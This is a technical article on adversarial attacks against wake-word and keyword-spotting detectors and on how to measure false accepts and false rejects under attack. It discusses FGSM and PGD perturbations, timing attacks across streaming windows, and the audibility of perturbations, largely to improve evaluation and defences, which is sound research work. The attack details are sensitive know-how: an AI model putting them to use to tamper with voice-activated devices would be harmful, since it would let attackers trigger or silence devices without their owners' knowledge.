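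Goodfellow and colleagues nevertheless found that the logits of one network followed a few straight lines as they increased ε on an image of the digit 4. The two results are compatible because the 250 percent figure covers changes in the gradient in every direction, whereas the score depends only on the slope along the step, which may be steadier. For a keyword spotter, the practical course is to measure the score at several values of ε rather than scale up from one measurement.

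A threshold can filter out the mistakes that FGSM causes in some highly nonlinear models. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function network, which is confident only near examples it has learned. FGSM caused errors on 55.4 percent of images, but the network's average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2 percent. An ordinary network averaged 97.6 percent confidence in its mistakes, so a strict threshold would not have filtered them out. A detector built like the radial basis function network might miss attacked keywords but would rarely fire on attacked speech. However, these networks generalise poorly, which limits their use.

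As the detector saturates, p approaches 1 and the slope of the loss −ln p with respect to the keyword's logit, −(1 − p), becomes tiny. This factor is the same for every input value, so taking the sign removes it and the step keeps its full size. In single-precision arithmetic, however, the posterior rounds to exactly 1 at a logit of about 17. The computed gradient and its sign are then zero, so FGSM returns the recording unchanged. A test would count the query as robust, although an attacker could get a usable gradient by differentiating the logit instead.

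According to López-Espejo and colleagues, networks that classify isolated clips tend to give very peaked posteriors, so this failure is most likely in tests on isolated clips. In the related field of speech denoising, *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) found that model size made little difference to robustness, and that the only protection in the models it tested came from obfuscated gradients, a type of defence known to be brittle.

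Attention over frames bends the score in another way. In the wake-word detector of Shan and colleagues, frame t has an internal representation h_t, from which the network calculates a relevance score e_t and a weight α_t:

e_t = v · tanh(W·h_t + b)

α_t = exp(e_t) / [exp(e_1) + … + exp(e_T)]

The detector's logit is a weighted average of the logits each frame would give alone. An attacker can therefore change it by altering a frame's logit or its weight. Suppose 40 keyword frames have a relevance score of 2 and would each give a logit of 5, while 60 other frames have a relevance score of 0 and would each give −3. The keyword frames receive 83 percent of the weight, and the detector's logit is 3.65. If a perturbation lowers their relevance scores to 0, they receive 40 percent and the detector's logit falls to 0.2, even though each frame would still give the same logit alone.

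A linear prediction from the starting point would understate the fall here, giving only about 2.2, because it treats the exponential weights as if they changed at a constant rate. The tanh function limits the fall, however, by keeping every relevance score within a fixed range.

### One window or every window

A detector on a device scores overlapping windows of a continuous audio stream and fires when any score exceeds the threshold. An attacker can therefore cause a false accept by raising just one window's score above the threshold, but to cause a false reject, the attacker has to keep the score of every window that contains the keyword below it.

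The number of windows that contain the whole keyword depends on the design. For a 0.6-second keyword, Shan and colleagues get 41 by moving a 100-frame window one frame at a time. In one of their set-ups, Wang and colleagues move a 90-frame window ten frames at a time, which gives three or four. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) uses 1.5-second windows every 0.1 seconds, which gives nine or ten. Its evaluation also accepts a detection up to half a second after the keyword ends, so an attacker would have to keep the score down for that half second too.

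Suppose ten windows matter and the attack has a 50 percent chance of succeeding in each. A false reject requires success in all ten, while a false accept requires only one. If the windows were independent, the chance of a false reject would be 0.5 to the power of ten, or about 0.1 percent, and the chance of a false accept would be about 99.9 percent. If all ten always gave the same result, both chances would be 50 percent. The real chances lie between these two cases, probably nearer the second, because neighbouring 1.5-second windows share 1.4 seconds of sound.

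An attacker who wants a false accept can also choose when to attack. In the detector with a threshold of 2.9, an average non-keyword window has a logit of −4 and needs a step of about 0.17. One window in a hundred has a logit above 0.65 and needs a step of at most 0.056, so waiting for such a window makes the necessary step about a third as large. An attacker who wants a false reject must perturb the keyword whenever the user says it.

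Overlap makes keywords harder to suppress, but it also gives each changed input an influence on several decisions. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, studied this effect. They divide the stream into pieces and let the model read the latest w pieces at each moment, after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ. If the attacker's average change per piece has size a, the model's average accuracy can fall by no more than

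w × erf(a / (2√2·σ))

where erf is the Gauss error function and a is the square root of the summed squares. For a = σ/4, the bound is about 20 percentage points with two pieces per window. With ten it is 99.5, which guarantees almost nothing. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated guarantees for a spotter of spoken digits: smaller windows gave stronger ones. They acknowledge that they have not proved the bound to be tight, so large windows may be safer in practice than it suggests.

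The guarantee covers average accuracy over the whole stream, so it is of limited use for wake words. If keywords occupy 1 percent of the windows, the detector can miss every keyword and still meet a guarantee that no more than 20 percent of decisions are wrong. The attacker can save the permitted change for the windows that contain keywords.

Kumar and colleagues distinguish between an attacker who can change each piece of audio only once and one who can change it differently for each window. An attacker using a loudspeaker is the first kind, because the same altered audio enters every window that covers it. The second kind needs access to the device between the microphone and the network. When an attacker works live, the earlier pieces in a window are already fixed by the time a new piece arrives. In the experiments with the first kind of attacker, the attack therefore changed only the newest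 piece, using PGD rather than a single step.

### Smoothing and alignment

Smoothing changes how many frame posteriors the attacker must move. For example, a detector might average the keyword posterior over 30 frames and fire above 0.8. If a keyword gives 0.95 in every frame and the attack reduces a frame to 0.27, changing seven of the 30 frames brings the average below the threshold. If other speech gives 0.12 and the attack raises a frame to 0.88, it must change 27 of the 30. A false accept still needs only one smoothed score above the threshold, but that score is much harder to produce. For a false reject, the average has to stay low as the smoothing window moves. If the posterior is high for 50 frames, the middle ten belong to every 30-frame window within that stretch, and lowering seven of them can keep all those averages below the threshold.

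Phrases of several words have a similar effect, because the detector multiplies the words' smoothed posteriors and takes the root of the product. If two words both have posteriors of 0.95, the score is 0.95, but reducing one posterior to 0.05 lowers the score to 0.22. An attacker can therefore suppress the phrase by attacking a single word, but has to raise both posteriors to make the detector fire on other speech. Streaming favours false accepts, while smoothing, long phrases and strict thresholds favour false rejects, so we can't tell from the number of windows alone which error is easier to cause.

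A step computed for one window may fail in the next because the detector applies different weights to the same frame there. Suppose the linear detector's weights switch sign every ten frames in every band. A step of 0.1 lowers the logit of the intended window by 4.0. It lowers the logit by 3.24 for the window one frame later, and by only 0.20 for the window five frames later. For the window ten frames later, the signs are exactly opposed, and the same perturbation *raises* the logit by 3.60. A detector could therefore miss the keyword in the window the attacker chose and detect it a tenth of a second later.

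Real networks should usually lose less of the effect, because their designers want them to recognise a keyword anywhere in the window. The network of Wang and colleagues, for example, averages its final features over time. An attacker can also add the losses of all the relevant windows before taking the sign, which is still a single step. But where the windows' slopes have opposite signs, they cancel, so the effect on each window is smaller than that of a step made for it alone.

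The attacker may not know where the detector's windows begin. The attack in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) adds a random length of silence to both ends of the audio at every iteration, so that the finished perturbation works at many offsets. A single-step attacker could do something similar by averaging the gradient over several offsets and then taking its sign once.

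Alignment is a more serious problem if the user speaks live and the attacker plays the perturbation separately. *AudioFool* (2023) points out that simulations usually start the speech and the perturbation at the same sample. A waveform step depends on phase, so even a tiny delay can make it ineffective. At 16,000 samples per second, a delay of eight samples, or half a millisecond, turns reinforcement into cancellation at 1,000 hertz. Attacks for this setting avoid relying on alignment. *AudioFool* uses sounds whose frequency content stays constant over time, and *GhostPrefix* (2026) puts a short adversarial sound before the speech. Alignment is less of a problem for an attacker who plays a prepared recording of the keyword, because the speech and the perturbation are already in the same file and only the detector's frame and window boundaries can shift.

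## How false accepts and false rejects are counted under attack

The same perturbations on the same detector can give a false reject rate (FRR) of 25 percent or 63 percent, depending on how the experimenter handles the threshold. The detector from the earlier examples has logits that average 4 for keywords and −4 for other speech, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. If its designer wants it to fire on 1 percent of unperturbed non-keyword clips, the threshold must be a logit of 0.65. An attack then moves the logit of every perturbed query by 2, down for keywords and up for other speech.

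### Frozen and retuned thresholds

| Queries perturbed | FAR per clip, frozen threshold | FRR, frozen threshold | FRR after retuning to 1% FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Keywords | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Other speech | 9.2% | 4.7% | 25% |
| Both | 9.2% | 25% | 63% |

With the threshold frozen at 0.65, the experimenter counts both false accepts and false rejects. To retune it, the experimenter raises the threshold until the false accept rate (FAR) on the test audio, including perturbed clips, returns to 1 percent, and then counts the missed keywords. FAR depends only on non-keyword speech, so an attack that changes only keywords requires no retuning. If the attack changes non-keyword speech, the threshold has to rise to 2.65, where the detector misses a quarter of unperturbed keywords and 63 percent of perturbed ones.

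Error rates at the frozen threshold describe a device that has already been sold, because the manufacturer chose the threshold before the attack. Error rates after retuning show how well the scores still separate keywords from other speech, which is useful to a designer. They describe a product under attack only if the manufacturer expected every non-keyword sound to be perturbed.

Researchers use both methods on ordinary audio. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* chooses the threshold on one set of recordings, allowing at most 0.5 false alarms an hour, and applies it unchanged to another. *Elementary, My Dear Watson* (2025), which detects keywords in brain recordings, also fixes its thresholds before testing. *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025) instead adjusts every model to give 0.1 false alarms an hour and compares their false reject rates.

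Adjusting the thresholds to give two models the same false-alarm rate is the fairer way to compare them on ordinary audio, because a frozen threshold does not hold that rate exactly at the designer's target. In *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, the original model gave 0.47 false alarms an hour on the test recordings and missed 4.51 percent of keywords, while a compressed version gave 0.26 and missed 6.72 percent. Some of the compressed version's extra misses may come from a stricter operating point. To test a defence, an experimenter can set the defended and undefended detectors to the same false-alarm rate on untouched audio, then freeze both thresholds and attack.

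One set of FGSM recordings is enough to draw a whole DET curve, because neither the size nor the direction of the step depends on the threshold. This does not work for an attack that stops as soon as the score crosses the threshold. Its recordings all score just past the threshold, so a slight change of threshold appears to correct nearly all the errors, but an attacker facing the new threshold would have perturbed the recordings slightly more.

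### Which queries to count

An experimenter can perturb every keyword recording or only those that the detector recognised beforehand. The second method gives a success rate, the share of recognised keywords that the attack suppresses. If no keyword that the detector missed at first becomes detectable after the attack, the two figures are related by

FRR under attack = FRR before + (1 − FRR before) × success rate

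The difference is small for clean speech but large in difficult conditions. Google's baseline detector missed 46.36 percent of keywords at a simulated distance of one metre, without any attack. An attack that suppressed 30 percent of the keywords it would otherwise have detected would raise the FRR to 62 percent, and a reader who saw only that figure would greatly overestimate the attack's effect.

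Attack success rates are hard to compare between two detectors, because each rate covers only the recordings that the detector recognised before the attack. A poor detector recognises only the clearest recordings, which may be the hardest to suppress, so attacks on it can have a lower success rate than attacks on a better detector even when it misses more keywords in total. Testing both detectors on the same recordings and reporting their error rates before and after the attack avoids this problem.

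The choice of denominator hardly matters for false accepts. If a detector wrongly fires on 1 percent of clips before the attack, excluding those clips changes the rate very little. Whether the attack perturbs keywords, other speech or both matters more, and a single error rate for a mixture of the two hides this. In the table above, an FRR of 4.7 percent could come from an unattacked detector or from one that has become nine times as likely to fire on other speech.

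### Decisions, clips and hours

A detector that moves its window forward every 100 milliseconds makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If 1 percent of those decisions are false accepts, it produces 360 an hour. If it instead falsely accepts 1 percent of separate one-second clips, it produces 36 an hour. A "1 percent FAR" (false accept rate) can therefore mean either figure, and both are too high for a product.

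The number of false alarms also depends on how firings are grouped. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* counts consecutive windows above the threshold as one event, and a new event can begin only after the score has dropped below the threshold and at least a second has passed. Under this rule, the 360 wrong decisions count as 36 false alarms if they come in runs of ten, but as 360 if they are all more than a second apart.

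In an extreme case, *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) reduced 1,194 raw alarms to 11 by analysing them over time. The system listens for screams rather than keywords, and one volunteer's phone produced a large share of the alarms, many of them close together. A sustained attack would produce similar clusters. A merging rule that keeps events at least a second apart limits the count to 3,600 false alarms an hour, even if the attack succeeds in every window.

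Per-clip and hourly false-alarm rates can look very different even for the same model. The uncompressed Moonshine encoder, a speech-recognition network used in *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, falsely detected a keyword in 0.98 percent of single-word clips, equivalent to 35 false alarms in an hour of such clips. On continuous audio it produced 0.47 false alarms an hour. The ratio of 75 is not a conversion factor, because the keywords, recordings and thresholds differed between the two tests, but it shows why multiplying a clip rate by 3,600 gives at best a rough estimate of a device's hourly false alarms.

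*Elementary, My Dear Watson* calculates hourly false alarms from precision P, the share of firings that are correct, recall R, the share of keywords found, and an assumed number of keywords per hour λ:

false alarms per hour = R × λ × (1/P − 1)

With P and R both at 0.9, the formula gives one false alarm an hour for ten keywords an hour, and 0.2 for two. But a television does not trigger fewer false alarms when the owner says the keyword less often. If the detector still makes one false alarm an hour when the owner says only two keywords, its precision falls to 0.64. The formula therefore works only if P is measured on audio in which keywords occur at rate λ. Counting false alarms directly over hours of non-keyword audio is safer.

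Under attack, an hourly rate also depends on how much of the hour the attacker perturbs. In the table's example, the attack makes the detector fire on 9.2 percent of non-keyword clips, or about 330 times an hour if the attacker perturbs every second of sound. This is a worst case for the amount of perturbed audio, not a forecast. For an attacker who plays n perturbed clips an hour, each with a chance q of succeeding, a better estimate is

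false accepts per hour ≈ ordinary rate + n × q

At an ordinary rate of 0.5 false accepts an hour, five perturbed clips would raise the expected number to about 0.96. One false accept may be all the attacker wants. The hourly figure is a worst case only for the attack tested, because a stronger attack or better timing could raise q.

### Matching detections to keywords in a stream

Most published tests avoid these problems by using *Speech Commands*, a public collection of one-second recordings of single words. López-Espejo and colleagues criticise it as a test of real detectors because the classes are about equally common and every clip contains a complete word. Some researchers join the clips into longer streams, but López-Espejo and colleagues found no standard way to do this.

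*Speech Commands* (2018), the paper that introduced the collection, includes a streaming test. Its baseline model matched 49.0 percent of the words, 46.0 percent correctly and 3.0 percent wrongly, with 0.0 percent false positives. The test counts a detection as a false positive only when there is no speech, so the 0.0 percent excludes detections triggered by the wrong word, which are the most worrying kind of false accept for a wake-word detector.

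MLCommons (2025), an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks, added a streaming wake-word test to its suite for very small devices in September 2025. MLCommons says the suite's earlier tests did not cover continuous input, in which earlier sound affects later decisions. The new test plays 20 minutes of synthesised audio with 50 instances of "Marvin" among music, speech and traffic noise. A detection is correct only if it comes within a second of the end of the word. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* allows at most eight false positives and eight false negatives, though the consortium's article on the test gives the limit for false negatives as seven.

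A device can pass the test with eight false positives in 20 minutes, or 24 an hour, and eight misses, or 16 percent of the keywords. Few customers would tolerate those error rates, but a loose limit is reasonable because the test compares hardware. An experimenter could perturb the same recording to measure an attack, but each extra miss would add two percentage points to the FRR, so the measurement would be coarse.

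The time allowed for a detection matters particularly for attacked audio, because a perturbation may delay a detection without preventing it, so that the user sees the device wake up a little slowly. *LibriSpeech-Real-QA* (2026), a benchmark for models that must respond when they hear a given word, accepts a response from the start of the word until a short grace period after its end. Any other response is a false alarm, so a late one counts as both a miss and a false alarm. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* allows half a second but counts false alarms on a separate stream without keywords, so a late detection is only a miss.

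### What accuracy hides

In the example from López-Espejo and colleagues, a working system and one that never fires both score 80 percent. The rates correspond to a sequence of ten words, two of them keywords. The working system finds one keyword and fires on one of the eight non-keywords.

Now suppose that an attack stops the working system from ever triggering. The system misses the keyword it had found but also no longer raises its false alarm, so its accuracy is still 80 percent. An experimenter who reported only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the attack had no effect.

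The classes in *Speech Commands* are about equally common, and López-Espejo and colleagues consider accuracy meaningful there. On a more realistic, unbalanced set, they also found that accuracy correlated strongly with F-score, which combines precision and recall. But that finding concerns ordinary models, and an attack may change misses and false accepts in very different proportions.

A drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret without the starting value. The abstract of Hwang's *Adversarial Robustness in Speech Commands* (2023), a thesis on a keyword spotter, reports that accuracy fell by 29.1 percent under FGSM and was 64.4 percent under the same attack before retraining. For PGD, it reports a drop of 62 percent and an accuracy of 21.0 percent. If the drops are in percentage points, the starting accuracy implied by the FGSM figures is 93.5 percent, and by the PGD figures 83 percent.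 The figures may come from different runs, but the two drops alone are not enough to calculate how much worse PGD was.

### Equal error rate and term-weighted value

The equal error rate is the value of FRR and per-clip FAR at the threshold where they are equal. For the example detector, this is 2.3 percent, at a logit of 0. At that threshold, the detector would fire wrongly 82 times in an hour of one-second clips. López-Espejo and colleagues note that this rate may be a poor way to compare systems when false alarms are more harmful than misses, because it describes the detector at a threshold nobody would choose.

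The equal error rate can stay almost the same while a detector gets worse at the threshold a designer might actually use. One compressed version of the Moonshine encoder had an equal error rate of 9.66 percent, against 9.67 percent for the original. But at a threshold chosen for a FAR of at most 1 percent, its FRR was 22.56 percent, against 18.81 percent for the original.

The equal error rate can also be misleading under attack, because calculating it amounts to retuning the threshold. Suppose an attacker plays a continuous sound that lowers every logit by 4, for both keywords and other speech. The equal error rate stays at 2.3 percent, because the threshold at which the two error rates are equal moves from 0 to −4. But a device with its threshold fixed at 0 would miss half of all keywords.

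The term-weighted value (TWV) accounts for one error being more serious than the other. It equals 1 minus FRR minus 999.9 times FAR, so a perfect detector scores 1 and one that never fires scores 0. The constant 999.9 comes from *The 2006 Spoken Term Detection Evaluation Plan* (2006), which set the rules for an evaluation of systems that search recorded speech for written terms. It reflects both how serious the two errors are relative to each other and how rarely a given term occurs.

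With one-second clips, the example detector has a TWV of about −21.8 at the equal-error threshold, far worse than a detector that is off. At the threshold for one false alarm an hour, it misses 29 percent of keywords and has a TWV of 0.43. An attack that lowers keyword logits by 2 raises the FRR to 67 percent and reduces the TWV to 0.05, hardly better than having no detector.

The constant fits only one definition of FAR. One false alarm an hour lowers TWV by 0.28 if there are 3,600 chances to make it, one per second, as in the 2006 evaluation. If the experimenter counts a decision every 100 milliseconds, there are 36,000 chances and the same false alarm lowers TWV by 0.03. TWV is also unhelpful when the attack perturbs other speech, because at the 9.2 percent FAR in the table it is about −91 and the FRR barely changes it. Listing the two error rates separately is plainer and lets readers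 weight them as they see fit.

### How large the perturbation is

Error rates from two attacks are comparable only if the perturbations are of similar size. Epsilon is one measure of that size. Another, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), compares the original waveform x with the perturbation δ over the whole recording. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) defines it as

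SNR = 20 · log10(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples. A higher SNR means a fainter perturbation. At 45 decibels, the level of the attacks in Hwang's abstract, the perturbation has 0.56 percent of the signal's amplitude. At 27 decibels, the level of the adversarial examples in *TransferBreaker* (2026), a paper on adversarial attacks and fine-tuned speech recognisers, it has about 4.5 percent, or 1/500 of the energy.

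FGSM on a waveform changes every sample by ε, so the SNR depends only on ε and the root-mean-square amplitude of the recording. If that amplitude is 0.05, on a scale where the largest possible sample is 1, an SNR of 45 decibels requires an ε of 0.00028, about nine steps of a 16-bit audio file. For a very quiet recording with an amplitude of 0.0025, the same SNR requires an ε of less than half a step, and saving the file with ordinary rounding would remove the perturbation. Experimenters should therefore save and reload the perturbed audio before testing the detector.

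A fixed ε changes quiet and loud recordings by the same amount, so quiet ones end up with a lower SNR. With ε at 0.001, the first recording has an SNR of 34 decibels and the second only 8. A fixed SNR gives quiet recordings a smaller step, which avoids obvious hiss but may also make them look more robust.

Converting an ε on log-Mel features into an SNR requires several assumptions. If the features are unscaled natural logarithms of energy, an ε of 0.1 raises or lowers the amplitude in each band by about 5 percent. If a waveform could reproduce those changes exactly without changing its phase, the SNR would be about 26 decibels. Relative to the speech, that perturbation has nine times the amplitude of a perturbation at 45 decibels, but it might not sound nine times as bad because it is loud only where the speech is loud.

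Even the meaning of ε can be unclear. Wang and colleagues use ε for the size of one step in the formula for their eight-step attack, but they also call their values of 0.1 to 0.4 the perturbation strength. If 0.1 is the step size, the total change could reach 0.8 unless a separate limit applies. The SNRs of 10 and 20 decibels they give for their test data describe the background noise, not the adversarial perturbation.

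### What "inaudible" needs as proof

Hwang calls a perturbation at an SNR of 45 decibels inaudible, which is plausible. When speech plays at a conversational 65 decibels, the perturbation is at about 20, quieter than the background in most rooms. Someone wearing good headphones might still hear it in a pause, because SNR is an average over the recording and doesn't reflect how much sound is masking the perturbation at each moment.

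At 27 decibels, *TransferBreaker* reports a steady hiss that may be faintly audible between words. Over about four hours of Polish speech, its perturbed recordings scored 0.97 out of 1 for intelligibility and 3.0 out of about 4.5 for quality on the computed measures STOI and PESQ, respectively. The high intelligibility score means that listeners could probably still make out the words, but they might also notice the hiss.

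A listening test provides stronger evidence. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* limited its perturbations using auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in time and pitch. It set the limits 12 decibels lower than usual because listeners in earlier studies had still heard perturbations that met the usual limits. FGSM performed worse than PGD under these limits.

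Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers then took an ABX test, in which a listener decides which of two recordings, A or B, is the same as a third, X. They judged 12 pairs and were right 59 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The difference was not significant, since the lower bound of the one-sided 95 percent confidence interval was 47.8 percent.

This result is some evidence that the perturbations are hard to hear, but failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. The data are compatible with listeners doing noticeably better than chance, and the paper concedes that a less conservative test might have found a significant difference. To prove inaudibility, a test would need the upper end of the interval to fall below a level fixed in advance, such as 55 percent, and would have to use the recordings and loudness of the attack in question.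 When the same researchers relaxed the masking limits for simulated loudspeaker playback, from 12 decibels below the usual level to 6 decibels below it, they could hear a slight crackling.

### What a test report should state

- The threshold, the audio on which the experimenter chose it, and whether it stayed frozen under attack.
- Whether the attack perturbed keywords, other speech or both, whether it left out queries that the detector already got wrong, and the error rates on the same queries beforehand.
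- FRR and FAR as separate figures, with the counts behind them and the results for random noise of the same size.
- Whether FAR is per decision, per clip or per hour, with the time between decisions, the rule for merging detections and the time allowed for a correct one.
- For an hourly rate, the number of hours and how much of that audio the attacker perturbed.
- Whether the step changed the waveform or the features, any rescaling, the number of steps and their total limit, and the SNR if there is a waveform.
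- For any claim of inaudibility, who listened, on what equipment and with what confidence interval.

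## Experiments on detectors with an accept threshold

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Improving End-to-end Attention-based Small-footprint Keyword Spotting*, applied FGSM to a wake-word detector, which performed far worse on the perturbed queries. They then retrained the detector on those queries, and it missed 45.6 percent fewer keywords than the original on recordings from a smart speaker, at one false alarm an hour.

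### The attack and the retraining

The detector used attention over frames, like the one Shan and colleagues had published a year earlier. Changhao Shan and Lei Xie worked on both. The abstract of the 2019 paper gives no layer sizes or input features, so the 2018 design is the best guide to what the attack had to change. The most accurate version of the 2018 design has only about 84,000 parameters.

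An attacker who shifts the attention weights interferes with something such a detector relies on heavily. Shan and colleagues compared three versions with the same kind of recurrent layers at one false alarm an hour. The version that scored frames separately missed 6.38 percent of keywords, the one that averaged all frames equally missed 3.22 percent, and the one that learned its weights missed 1.93 percent.

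Two other details of the 2018 design would affect an FGSM step. It rescales each band according to that band's recent level instead of using plain log-Mel energies, so an ε of 0.1 on its features does not correspond to a fixed number of decibels. The network also trains on 189-frame clips but scores 100-frame windows when it runs, so a step calculated on a whole training clip would not match any single window. It is unclear whether either detail applies to the 2019 detector.

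Wang, Sun and colleagues calculated FGSM examples from the gradients of a well-trained detector and found that these could "dramatically degrade" its performance. In the abstract, they do not quantify the degradation, give ε, or specify whether the step changed features or waveforms and whether they perturbed keyword queries, other queries or both. The degradation could mean that both errors became more common, if they perturbed every query, or that only false rejects did, if they perturbed only the keywords. Its size also depends on whether they retuned the threshold.

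The experiment is therefore evidence that one step can seriously harm a small attention-based detector, but it does not show how large the harm is or what size of perturbation causes it. Three of the team, Wang, Sun and Xie (2019), repeated the conclusion later that year in *Virtual Adversarial Training for DS-CNN Based Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*, which called compact keyword spotters very vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations and proposed a different way to train them.

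The team added the perturbed queries to the training data and retrained the network. A keyword recording that FGSM pushed below the threshold keeps its keyword label, so the network learns to give the same answer for the original and the altered version. The 45.6 percent reduction is relative, so a detector that missed 10 percent of keywords would miss 5.4 percent after retraining. The abstract doesn't give the original miss rate.

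The retraining figure was measured on the team's unattacked smart-speaker recordings, so it is not evidence that the retrained detector withstands FGSM. In their survey, López-Espejo and colleagues say the method drastically reduces false alarms as well as misses. This is compatible with a result reported only as FRR, because a detector that fires less often on other speech can use a lower threshold at the same false-alarm rate and so miss fewer keywords.

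### What seven hours of test audio can show

According to the survey by López-Espejo and colleagues, the data for the experiment come from the TicKasa Fox, a smart speaker made by the Chinese company Mobvoi, and contain one Mandarin keyword. The dataset is private, so outsiders can't rerun the experiment.

| | Total length | Keyword clips | Other clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 67 hours | 20,000 | 54,000 |
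| Test | 7 hours | 2,000 | 5,900 |

One false alarm an hour in a seven-hour test is at most seven false alarms. If false alarms occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

where μ is the number expected over the whole test. The 95 percent interval for μ runs from the value at which seven or more events would have a probability of 2.5 percent to the value at which seven or fewer would. For a count of seven, that is 2.8 to 14.4. The true rate at the chosen threshold could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1 false alarms an hour.

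Seven false alarms is also the most favourable count, because the seven hours include the keyword clips. Keyword clips in the test data of Shan and colleagues averaged 1.9 seconds. At that length, 2,000 clips would take up about an hour, leaving six hours and six false alarms, and the interval would be 0.4 to 2.2 false alarms an hour. Shan and colleagues had about 37 hours of non-keyword audio, which narrows the interval to between 0.7 and 1.4, and a hundred hours would narrow it to between 0.8 and 1.2.

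The headline reduction in misses depends on these few false alarms because they determine the threshold. To get one false alarm an hour, the experimenter sets the threshold so that only the six or seven highest-scoring non-keyword sounds exceed it. Another seven hours of television and conversation would contain different sounds, which would give a different threshold and FRR.

The example detector from the earlier sections, with mean logits of 4 and −4, misses 29 percent of keywords at a true rate of one false alarm an hour. It misses 38 percent if the threshold really gives 0.4 false alarms an hour, and 23 percent if it gives 2.1. A better detector, with means of 5.5 and −5.5, misses 2.0 percent at one false alarm an hour, 3.5 percent at 0.4 and 1.2 percent at 2.1. For a good detector, chance in the choice of test audio could therefore change the measured FRR almost threefold, which is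 more than the factor of 1.8 that a 45.6 percent reduction represents.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to Wang, Sun and colleagues. Chance could produce the whole improvement only if it made the threshold too strict for the original detector, too lenient for the retrained one, or both. If both detectors were run on the same seven hours of audio, a sound that scored high on one would often have scored high on the other, and some of the chance error in the two thresholds would cancel. The rest would remain because retraining changes which sounds score highest.

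The misses themselves are a second source of uncertainty. With a misses before retraining and b after, an approximate 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two rates is

ln(b/a) ± 1.96 · √(1/a + 1/b)

on a logarithmic scale. For 2,000 keywords and a reduction of about 45.6 percent, this gives the following ranges.

| FRR before | Misses before | Misses after | Range for the change in FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
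| 1% | 20 | 11 | 74% lower to 15% higher |
| 2% | 40 | 22 | 67% to 7% lower |
| 5% | 100 | 54 | 61% to 25% lower |
| 10% | 200 | 109 | 57% to 31% lower |

These ranges treat the two counts as independent, which makes them too wide if both versions were tested on the same keywords. They also treat the threshold as fixed, which makes them too narrow. If the original detector missed about 2 percent, one more or one fewer miss after retraining would change the headline figure by 2.5 percentage points. The decimal in 45.6 is therefore meaningless, and the test supports little more precision than "roughly half". Retraining probably did help, but the test doesn't show how much it would help on another seven hours of audio or another speaker.

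A later result suggests a smaller benefit. In the 2024 experiments mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues at Meta tried plain retraining on adversarial examples as a baseline for their own method. It lowered the FRR by 1 percent in mild noise and 16 percent in stronger noise, compared with their best detector trained without such examples. Their threshold was also better determined, because a 1 percent FAR on 10,000 non-keyword clips is a hundred false accepts. The experiment was not a replication, since they used an eight-step attack and a different kind of network. Their comparison detector had also already trained on noisy and distorted speech, which may have brought some of the same benefit.

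### Whether ordinary errors are adversarial examples

Wang, Sun and colleagues consider it natural to treat the queries that a detector falsely accepts or rejects in ordinary use as a kind of adversarial example. If they are right, that would explain why training on calculated perturbations also reduces misses that no one caused deliberately. But the retraining result doesn't show that they are right, because many kinds of extra training data can reduce misses.

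The idea also fits awkwardly with the same abstract's definition of an adversarial example as a misclassified input that differs only slightly from a correctly classified original. A keyword that somebody mumbles across a kitchen has no such original, although an experimenter could supply one by asking the same person to repeat the keyword, aligning the recordings in time and pairing each missed recording with the most similar one that the detector recognised.

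If the features in such a pair differ by several standard deviations, the miss is not the result of a small perturbation in the sense of FGSM. If they differ by a few tenths of a standard deviation, the experimenter can count how many features changed in the direction that FGSM would have chosen. Chance alone would give about 50 percent agreement, and even 60 percent would matter, as in the earlier linear example. However, neighbouring features tend to vary together, so agreement can differ from 50 percent by chance. The experimenter can estimate the size of this variation from pairs of recordings that the detector recognised both times.

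False accepts are harder to fit into the idea, because the sound that triggers the detector is often a different phrase that resembles the keyword. *Generating Adversarial Samples For Training Wake-up Word Detection Systems Against Confusing Words* (2022) calls such phrases "adversarial samples". Its test data include about 16,000 recordings, by 30 new speakers, of 12 patterns of words easily confused with the keyword. Adding synthesised speech of this type to the training data reduced the FRR from 68.60 to 9.81 percent at twenty false alarms an hour. The method needed no gradients, and the phrases are not slightly altered copies of other recordings. A detector can therefore learn to resist confusing phrases whether or not they resemble FGSM examples.

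### False accepts in speaker verification

A speaker verifier decides whether a recording comes from the person the speaker claims to be. Like a wake-word detector, it accepts the recording if a single score exceeds a threshold, and a false accept lets in an impostor. Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018) attacked a speaker verifier with FGSM in *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*. They report the error rates and the ε, which are missing from the wake-word abstract.

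Their network turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice. It compares the embedding u of the new recording with v, the average of the embeddings from several earlier recordings of the claimed speaker, by taking the cosine of the angle between them. It then multiplies the cosine by a learned number a, adds another learned number b and converts the result into a probability. With the usual logistic function σ, this is

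p = σ(a · cos(u, v) + b)

If a is positive and the verifier accepts when p exceeds 0.5, it accepts when the cosine exceeds −b/a. Training therefore sets the threshold, which stays fixed during the attack. Kreuk and colleagues deliberately avoided the equal error rate, which would have meant retuning the threshold.

They trained separate networks on two speech datasets, YOHO and NTIMIT, and on two kinds of features, 65-band Mel spectra and MFCCs. In about half of the trials, the speaker was not the person claimed. The FGSM step used an ε between 0.2 and 0.3. It changed only the new recording, because an attacker normally could not alter the recordings already on file.

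The table gives FAR as the share of impostor recordings that the verifier accepted. Kreuk and colleagues don't give the FRR, but it follows approximately from the accuracy and the FAR if exactly half the trials were impostors:
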